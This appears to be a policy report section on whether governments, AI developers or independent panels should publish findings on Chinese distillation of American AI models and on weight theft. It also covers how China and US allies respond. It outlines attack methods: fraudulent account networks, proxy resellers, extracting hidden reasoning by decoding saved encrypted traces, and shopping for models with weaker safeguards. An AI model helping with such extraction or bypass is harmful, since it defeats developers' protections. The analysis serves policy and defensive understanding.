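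Penalties could also hurt American businesses. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner examined the use of Chinese models at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for companies that have built products on Chinese models, and that cloud providers would have to screen customers more carefully. It suggests licences and transition periods to limit disruption. A government could avoid these problems by publishing findings without automatic penalties.

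Adding a company to the Entity List might also achieve little. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the United States had not listed any company over distillation. But Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already listed for other reasons, and the agencies say it went on to distil billions of tokens from an American model. Restrictions on buying American goods did not stop it from accessing American models through other routes.

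FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, argues that distillation lets China get around American controls on AI chips, which is a reason to act even if no single measure is enough. A public list might still help cloud companies refuse suspicious customers and help allies find proxy sellers on their own territory. Those uses depend more on accurate names than on shaming the distiller, and the proxy sellers may be more useful to name than the six companies Washington has already accused.

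## Could AI developers publish them instead?

AI developers already publish findings on distillation, and began before the US government. Anthropic named three Chinese companies two months before the White House memo of April 2026 and more than six months before the agencies' September advisory. But developers mostly see only what happens on their own systems, which is rarely enough to judge whether a government kept a promise. None of their main reports in 2026 describes a theft of model weights.

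### Anthropic's three accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation attacks and gave the number of exchanges for each. Anthropic named them with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, information from partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

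The evidence varied by company. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent coordinated traffic, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared MiniMax's activity with that company's public product roadmap. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

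This is good evidence if Anthropic described it accurately, but readers had to take that on trust. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published no addresses, account records or researchers' names. An outsider could look up MiniMax's roadmap but not the traffic that supposedly matched it.

Anthropic made the second accusation in a letter to US lawmakers in June. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which cited a copy of the letter seen by Reuters.

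In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The last column below shows the daily average for each total, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
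| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Neither comparison is reliable, because Anthropic did not explain why it chose these periods. If it picked DeepSeek's busiest two weeks, the daily average overstates DeepSeek's activity.

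The two Alibaba totals are also hard to reconcile. If the June letter was complete, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from June 6 to the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed in June, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from new activity and how much from better detection.

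Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. It wrote that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which would not appear as SenseTime's traffic. It also alleged that MiniMax had set up a shell company to resell access to American models. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax did this to collect training data, partly because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But a reseller might offer only those models because customers wanted them. Anthropic did not name the shell company, so reporters could not look for its owners in business registers.

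The US agencies' advisory and Anthropic named some of the same companies, but only the advisory named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime. StepFun may have targeted other developers' models, or Anthropic may have missed it.

### OpenAI and Google

On September 30, OpenAI also described a distillation campaign against its models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the company first noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by July 28, when it stopped the campaign, the activity had grown to 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether the rest was connected. It gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details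 "for security reasons".

Anthropic and OpenAI described much the same method. Both companies hide their models' raw reasoning from users. The distillers saved a coded or encrypted version of the reasoning from one conversation, then got the model to write it out in plain text in another. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing this.

These disclosures weaken one argument against describing distillation as theft. In July, Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that distillers had extracted hidden reasoning, but two developers now say that distillers have done so.

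Two developers blamed Moonshot for the same trick in the same summer, which makes the accusation more credible. But outsiders cannot tell whether the developers reached that conclusion independently. OpenAI shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that both companies belong to.

OpenAI also took its complaints to Congress in a letter of February 12, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun raising the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI made the letter public (FDD, 2026, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property*), but it appears to contain no totals like Anthropic's.

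OpenAI's most regular publications are its reports on misuse. It had been publishing them for two years when *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* came out in February 2026. The June 2026 edition, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two groups of accounts that used ChatGPT for propaganda and does not discuss theft.

Still, the June edition is a useful model for a report on theft because OpenAI explained the limits of its attribution. It judged that one group probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The other group used language typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". OpenAI also printed screenshots of posts on X that contained text from ChatGPT, so outsiders could examine part of the campaign, but a distillation campaign leaves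 no public posts.

Google has been the most reluctant to name anyone. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Google's threat intelligence group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract a model's reasoning, but did not identify the actors. Lack of expertise was probably not the reason, since Google owns Mandiant, which exposed Unit 61398.

Readers can easily miss this distinction. Elsewhere in the same paper, CNAS writes that all three developers' reports attribute campaigns to particular Chinese entities. In written testimony to the House's China committee, Mahmood likewise listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms. A recurring report could prevent this confusion by grading each case, with one grade for "theft confirmed, culprit unknown".

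### What a developer can see

CNAS divides the useful clues into four groups: what a user asks, who the user appears to be, where the request comes from, and how the user behaves over time. A developer sees nearly all of this when customers use its own service. It might notice that hundreds of new accounts share a payment card and send almost identical prompts.

AI developers see much less of how their models are used when customers reach them through a cloud provider. Amazon promises not to share its cloud customers' prompts or the models' answers with the developers. A distiller that divides its requests among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon leaves each company with only part of the evidence. Routing services, which pass requests from many customers to many models, can also hide which customer sent a request.

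Even on its own service, a developer can attribute traffic to the wrong company. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. In September, it found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing every exchange from those accounts to Alibaba would inflate Alibaba's total. Anthropic did not explain how it divided the traffic.

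A developer usually cannot see what a distiller does with its model's answers. But some of the accused companies used Claude for their own engineering, which let Anthropic see some of their internal work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Anthropic also wrote that Alibaba used the extracted reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen model. These claims go much further than reporting a suspicious pattern of prompts, and the accused companies' internal records could confirm or refute them. Companies can avoid exposing such evidence by using their own models for sensitive work.

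Even a developer that knows a company trained on its model's answers will struggle to measure how much the company gained. The cleanest test would be to train the Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that the training runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI developers have the most difficulty seeing who ordered a distillation campaign. Anthropic found that one of the users whose requests Moonshot had secretly forwarded to Claude was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. That user was analysing surveillance footage and thought they were using Moonshot's own model, so the incident suggests at most that someone connected with the army was a Moonshot customer, not that the state was involved in the distillation.

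With stolen weights, too, the developer's records might prove the loss without showing which government, if any, received the files.

### Reasons to distrust the developers

The developers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. It said that distillation makes Chinese progress look like proof that the controls have failed, and that the campaigns "reinforce the rationale for export controls". Lawfare reports that the June letter warned of a "massive subsidy" to America's geopolitical competitors and of help for the Chinese army.

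A commercial motive can also affect which details a company includes. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's leading public model, because Fable's safeguards were too strong. Zhipu then allegedly turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, which it thought had weaker safeguards. These details are relevant to anyone studying the attack, but they are also good advertising for Fable.

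The strongest version of this complaint is about what the developers leave out. The September advisory supports Anthropic's general account, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic invented its numbers. But all the companies it named are Chinese, although Elon Musk testified that American companies distil one another's models too. Anthropic might reply that a hidden campaign with thousands of false accounts is different from ordinary distillation. A published threshold, applied to developers in every country, would let readers judge whether Anthropic was being consistent.

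The accusers' own conduct makes some readers less sympathetic. Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian has a connection to the dispute, since Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. Even if the accusers are hypocritical, that does not make the account records false.

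### Reasons for developers to keep quiet

A developer can report distillation fairly comfortably. It can present itself as a victim of fraud, describe how it caught the culprits and announce better defences. Reporting stolen weights would be far more embarrassing, because the developer would have to admit that it had failed to protect its most valuable asset. Investors and business customers might leave or sue. That these reports don't mention weight theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

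The explicit negative statements are more useful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators did not break its encryption or "compromise a database". Anthropic wrote that it had seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models. Developers could add a similar statement about weights to every edition and describe what their monitoring would have caught. They would then have to decide each year whether they could still truthfully repeat it.

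A developer may also avoid publishing accusations because it fears retaliation. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the Chinese government has few commercial ways to punish it. A company with Chinese customers, staff or suppliers has more to lose. A Chinese company could also sue a private accuser for libel, while American law generally protects the federal government from such suits.

Developers do have advantages over a government. They collect the data themselves and can spot a campaign while it is still running, as Anthropic did with MiniMax before that company released the model it was training. They can also make accusations when diplomats would prefer to stay silent. According to Sokhansanj, Anthropic published a policy paper that highlighted distillation while Trump was visiting China in May. State Department officials would have found that much harder to do.

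AI developers do not always publish quickly, though. OpenAI waited two months after stopping the July campaign to publish its account, and Anthropic published its account of Xiaomi's March and April activity in September. Other developers would therefore still need private warnings.

### Would the law force them to report stolen weights?

Two state laws require developers to report serious incidents, but neither is likely to reveal much about theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Accessing or copying a model's weights without permission counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer would not have to report that a spy agency had copied its model and used it for research.

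The public also would not see most of what developers did report, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary, but it will combine the incidents and will not identify the developers. Large developers also have to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, which helps readers judge their security but does not show whether it has failed.

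New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered weight theft that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Later amendments appear to have replaced this with California's narrower definition.

Neither definition of weight theft covers ordinary distillation. This is not an oversight, because the laws are meant to warn officials about physical danger. A legislature that wanted a public record of AI theft would have to remove the injury condition and require officials to publish at least the number of confirmed thefts.

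### Reporting alone, together or through an outsider

Of the three forms, only separate company reports exist publicly. They are quick and detailed, and they let readers compare accounts from competing companies. But their counts are inconsistent, each report gives a narrow view, and any company is free to stop publishing. Companies could make the counts consistent by agreeing on a few common measures, such as exchanges per month and the share of traffic they could attribute with high confidence.

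A joint report could also combine evidence that no single developer has. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is the obvious publisher. If two members separately traced the same accounts to the same company, a joint finding would be stronger than either accusation alone. If they disagreed, the forum could publish the disagreement, as the State Department did with one over Cuba in 2005.

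So far members have used the forum to exchange information privately, and it appears to have published no joint findings that name distillers. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that members were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Competitors that swap details about customers, or agree on whom to refuse, can look like a cartel. Just Security thinks narrow sharing of security data would probably survive a court challenge, but expects cautious company lawyers to limit it until the government gives clearer guidance.

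The government has addressed a similar antitrust concern before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to sharing information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, an advocacy organization, has asked the two agencies for a new statement covering distillation. Sokhansanj, who doubts that distillation is theft, also supports a narrow antitrust exemption. Such an exemption should clearly cover the exchange of technical evidence, but publishing a joint accusation against a competitor might need separate protection.

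Even with legal protection, a joint report would not be independent, because the developers writing it would all be rivals of the accused, and many would gain from the same restrictions on Chinese companies. They might also weaken the wording until every developer could accept it.

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 report by the American research organization RAND, recommended a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical and policy experts from companies and universities, with no government members. The consortium would investigate major cyberattacks with the victims' cooperation and publish its findings and methods so that other experts could challenge them.

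Nobody appears to have created the consortium. The most similar organization may be the CyberPeace Institute, founded in 2019 and based in Geneva, but it focuses on helping victims and documenting harm. The consortium would have had trouble getting evidence, because governments would not hand over secret intelligence and victims had little reason to open their systems to a body that could embarrass them. Leaving governments out would have made it more independent, but would also have cut it off from some of the best evidence about who gave an order.

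An independent panel might be better suited to investigating distillation than most cyberattacks, because the developers already want to publish and much of the evidence is in account records they control. The panel could inspect a sample of those records in confidence, check whether the traffic came from the accused company and ask that company for a reply. It could then publish a verdict without revealing the detection methods. The panel would need its own funding and the right to publish conclusions the developer disliked. Otherwise, it would only be endorsing the developer's claim.

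Stolen weights would be harder to investigate, since a developer could decline to invite the panel. Developers could agree in advance, before they knew whether the result would embarrass them, to give it access after any suspected theft. But even then, it could usually establish only that a theft had happened and perhaps which group carried it out. To judge whether a state had broken a no-theft commitment, the panel would need evidence from a government, an insider or the accused company.

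## How would accused states and allies receive findings on AI theft?

Chinese officials rejected every major American accusation of AI theft in 2026, usually within days, and would probably reject a yearly finding too. But they gave several reasons, and a later report would need a different answer to each. America's allies have said much less, although American diplomats raised the matter around the world.

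### China's answers

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April memo "baseless allegations" and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to The Nightly's *US issues global warning over allegations China is stealing intellectual property*. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) reports that by the end of that week the embassy was describing the charges as "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress".

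In July, after American officials threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry offered something closer to a factual defence. It complained that Washington was ignoring how soon after one another the leading Chinese and American models had been released, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The implied argument is that Chinese companies had no time to copy.

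Some Americans made the same point about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said that Anthropic's Fable had been public only since July 1, 15 days before K3 came out. But July 1 was when Anthropic restored access to Fable after suspending it on June 12 under an American government order, so distillers could have used it before the suspension. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models. The short gap is a good reason to doubt that Fable explains most of K3's ability, but it does not show that Moonshot took nothing.

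Two Chinese ministries replied to the September advisory on the same day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Stan (2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*) pointed out that the foreign ministry had not addressed any of the allegations about particular companies or how they routed their requests.

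These replies contain three separate objections: the companies did not do it, it was not wrong, and Americans do it too.

Beijing would find it hard to deny distillation altogether, because Chinese researchers have published papers about doing it. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 to generate training material. Neither paper is evidence of false accounts, so Beijing could accept that Chinese companies distil American models and still deny the fraud. It has not yet done so. DeepSeek has denied only that it intentionally trained its V3 model on synthetic data from OpenAI.

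The White House also accepts distillation, so defending the technique as normal does not answer the main American complaint, which is about false accounts and the evasion of bans. The Chinese ministries have not publicly defended either practice.

Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases be intellectual property theft. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but was open to acting when it amounted to theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

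That account comes from one side, but the obvious next question for American officials is what conduct China itself considers theft. Stolen weights may be the easiest place to start, because Chinese law already treats some copying of models as wrongful. In 2025 a Beijing court held that the company behind a camera app had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app.

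### Accusing the accuser

The State Department published its 2010 Compliance Report in late July, and in early August Russia's foreign ministry responded with its own list of alleged American breaches. One was the conversion of missile silos at Vandenberg, in California, to launch missile interceptors. The American report already included a section on American conduct, but this self-assessment did not prevent the Russian reply. The exchange did little visible harm to arms control, and the Senate approved New START that December.

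China has published many reports on American hacking. In 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In December 2024 another Chinese cybersecurity agency alleged that American intelligence had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese technology companies. In April 2025 police in the city of Harbin named three people they called NSA agents and offered rewards for information about them.

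American allies do not appear to have endorsed any of these charges, but some Chinese complaints about American spying have a good basis. In 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at the Chinese company Huawei. American officials replied that they do not give stolen secrets to American companies. The same distinction between spying for the government and stealing for companies later shaped the 2015 promise on cyber theft. If a no-theft commitment banned copying AI models for any purpose, a similar operation against a Chinese developer would break it.

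A yearly American report on AI theft would probably lead to a yearly Chinese one. Without a shared commitment, each government would choose its own standard, and other countries could not compare the two lists of accusations. If both had signed the same text, a Chinese counter-report could be useful, because officials would have to explain which terms the other side had broken.

### Would a yearly report spoil the talks?

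American accusations have repeatedly come just before important meetings, and the meetings have gone ahead. The White House released its April memo weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing. The agencies published the September advisory 12 days before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York and set up the AI dialogue. That was also about two weeks before Trump was due to host Xi. In November, Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales two days before the Shenzhen summit opened.

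It is harder to tell what harm the accusations did. The September and November meetings produced no announced agreement on distillation, but the two sides might have avoided such a difficult subject even without the accusations.

Six days before the September talks, Khalid argued against raising the American complaints about distillation. They were on the agenda with joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks and a proposal for AI developers to police themselves and share data on threats. Khalid argued that both governments share the problems behind the other two items, while the distillation complaints are a grievance that could ruin the meeting and leave the United States with nothing. Khalid thought the two governments would do better to agree on rules of conduct. These could cover which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what to do when an AI system does something neither government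 ordered.

The talks went better than Khalid feared and produced, among other things, an American proposal for a channel on AI incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel does not require strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Governments can apparently cooperate on accidents while they argue about theft. But the complaint itself has led to no known concession, so Khalid's view of it has held up so far.

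The opposite argument is that staying silent encourages more theft. Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a lot from distillation and pay almost nothing for it, and that American companies cannot change this just by improving their defences. Recurring findings would give Congress a record to act on.

Public accusations have not stopped the conduct either. Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek in February, then reported millions more exchanges from both companies that summer. The companies might have taken more if nobody had named them. Just Security proposes backing a public list with the threat of sanctions.

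Sanctions also pose the greater risk to talks. In September, according to Xinhua, China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States took action to suppress Chinese AI companies, but it did not threaten countermeasures over further accusations. This suggests that a report without automatic penalties would mostly provoke angry statements, though Beijing might still retaliate over accusations alone.

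A fixed publication date could also help, because the Chinese government would find it harder to portray a report due every April as a move in that month's negotiations. But a White House preparing for a summit in May would have a strong reason to publish late or soften the text. The two governments could also discuss alleged thefts in a separate forum, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile complaints in the Standing Consultative Commission, so that safety talks need not begin with the allegations.

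### What Washington asked other governments to do

The State Department's cable of April 24 told diplomats around the world to speak to their foreign counterparts about "adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models", Dawn reports. Its stated purposes included warning about the risks of using distilled models and preparing for possible "follow-up and outreach" by the American government. The department wrote that distilled models appear to match the originals on some tests but don't match their full performance, and that the distillers strip out security protections.

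The published parts of the cable contain no request for governments to endorse the accusation. No foreign government appears to have said publicly how it replied.

By August, Washington was asking for much more. The Russian news site BFM.ru (2026), summarizing a Reuters report, described a letter the State Department had prepared for 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities. Washington wanted them all to give up Chinese AI, and those that refused could lose their place in the group or some of their access to American AI.

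This gave allies more reason not to agree with the United States. An ally that endorsed a finding on distillation in April would only have criticized some Chinese companies. After August, the same endorsement would also have strengthened an American argument for making the ally's own businesses stop using Chinese models.

### Who signed the advisories?

Allied governments often join American agencies in accusing Chinese hackers. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries signed an advisory that named three Chinese technology companies, according to *UK allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign* (2025), a notice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Agencies from ten countries later signed the NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), which came out on the same day as the White House's memo on distillation. But only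 American agencies signed the September advisory on distillation, according to the NSA's announcement.

The contrast has a counterexample, which makes it less telling than it looks. Two weeks before the distillation advisory, the FBI, NSA and US Cyber National Mission Force issued *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning about Chinese hacking, without any foreign partner. The hackers' targets included foreign networks as well as American ones.

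| Date | Subject | Countries whose agencies signed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chinese companies that support hacking | United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, Spain |
| April 2026 | Networks of hacked devices | United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
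| August 2026 | The QTFY hacking group | United States |
| September 2026 | Distillation of American models | United States |

The missing signatures do not show that allies rejected the charge of distillation. The agencies may never have asked allies to sign, perhaps to publish quickly or because American developers had supplied evidence in confidence.

Allies might also be less interested in the distillation advisory simply because the victims were all American companies. The hacking networks in the April advisory consist mostly of home and small-office routers and other connected devices, so allied agencies had their own citizens and companies to protect. NCSC gives the example of Raptor Train, a network that infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024 and was controlled by a Chinese company. If a Chinese developer ran a similar distillation campaign against Mistral, the French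 AI company, France would have more reason to sign.

### Why allies might hold back

Many people use Chinese models because they are cheap, and anyone can download and adapt the open ones. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In early September, Chinese models were ahead of American ones on OpenRouter for the 19th week in a row. These figures leave out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and do not show how much of the use comes from allied countries.

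AI Singapore, a government-backed programme in a country with close ties to the United States, built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. The Japanese company Abeja has built Japanese-language models on Qwen with support from a government programme. Officials in either country would have to consider such projects before endorsing a finding that might lead to sanctions on Alibaba.

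Allied governments have acted against Chinese AI when they saw a risk to themselves. Dawn reports that many Western and some Asian governments have banned officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy. Acting on a finding of theft, however, would mainly benefit American developers.

Some allies also doubt that Washington will treat them fairly. In June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most powerful models, which cut off users in Europe. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Austrian outlet News.at reports the same statement and identifies the models as Mythos and Fable in *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Virkkunen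 added that the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty.

A European company that switched from a Chinese model to Fable because of the April warning would have lost access to Fable within two months. Anthropic restored access on July 1, but a downloaded Chinese model would have kept working throughout.

American officials have also tied the accusations to winning the AI race. On the day of the September advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", as Chan reports. Even if the evidence is sound, an ally might reasonably wonder whether a finding was meant to stop fraud or to protect an American lead.

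The United States has spied on its friends too. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Documents from Snowden also indicated that the agency had targeted Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. These cases make American complaints about theft sound hypocritical, but they have not prevented cooperation. Germany signed both joint advisories on Chinese hacking, and three German agencies signed the one in April 2026. Resentment about past spying seems to matter less to governments than whether they face the same threat.

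### What would make an endorsement more likely?

The closest precedent for allies endorsing such findings came in December 2018. American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from companies around the world and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. Britain, Australia and several other allies publicly blamed the ministry for the same campaign. The British government also said the hacking broke promises China had made to Britain and the G20 in 2015.

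Sharing evidence in advance has the best support, since it helped persuade NATO governments about the Russian missile. Officials writing a report on AI theft could show allied agencies the developers' account records long enough before publication for the allies to disagree.

Some evidence also supports seeking confirmation from a second country. British officials made their own assessment of the 2018 hacking, and Dutch intelligence had independent information about the Russian missile. These cases show that governments with their own evidence endorse findings, but they don't show that the endorsement persuades others. It is an inference that a second country's confirmation would have the same effect in cases of AI theft. The best candidates might be countries where proxy services sell access to American models, since their police could obtain payment records that no developer has.

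The value of including findings on American conduct is almost entirely inferred. The Compliance Report has contained a self-assessment for decades, but there is no clear case in which it helped win over an ally. A more specific self-assessment might do better. The Chinese commerce ministry says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. American officials could check whether those companies used false accounts or broke the models' licences, and publish the answer. If the licences allowed distillation, officials could use that finding to answer the charge of double standards. If they did not, allies would see that the United States was willing to criticize its own companies.

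The promises of 2015 are partial evidence for having rules that also bind the reporting country. They applied to every government that made them, so in 2018 Britain could cite a standard of its own instead of saying that China had broken an American law. However, the allies in 2018 were also victims of the hacking, so it is unclear from this case how much the shared rule mattered.

For AI, an American promise to China alone would be less useful to allies than a commitment they had all signed. Deciding what such a commitment should forbid would be hard. If it banned only theft that helps companies, as the 2015 US-China agreement did, American intelligence agencies could keep targeting Chinese models for national security, and Chinese agencies could claim the same purpose when they stole American ones. Compliance would be much easier to judge under a ban on copying model weights for any purpose,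 but that ban would also apply to the NSA.
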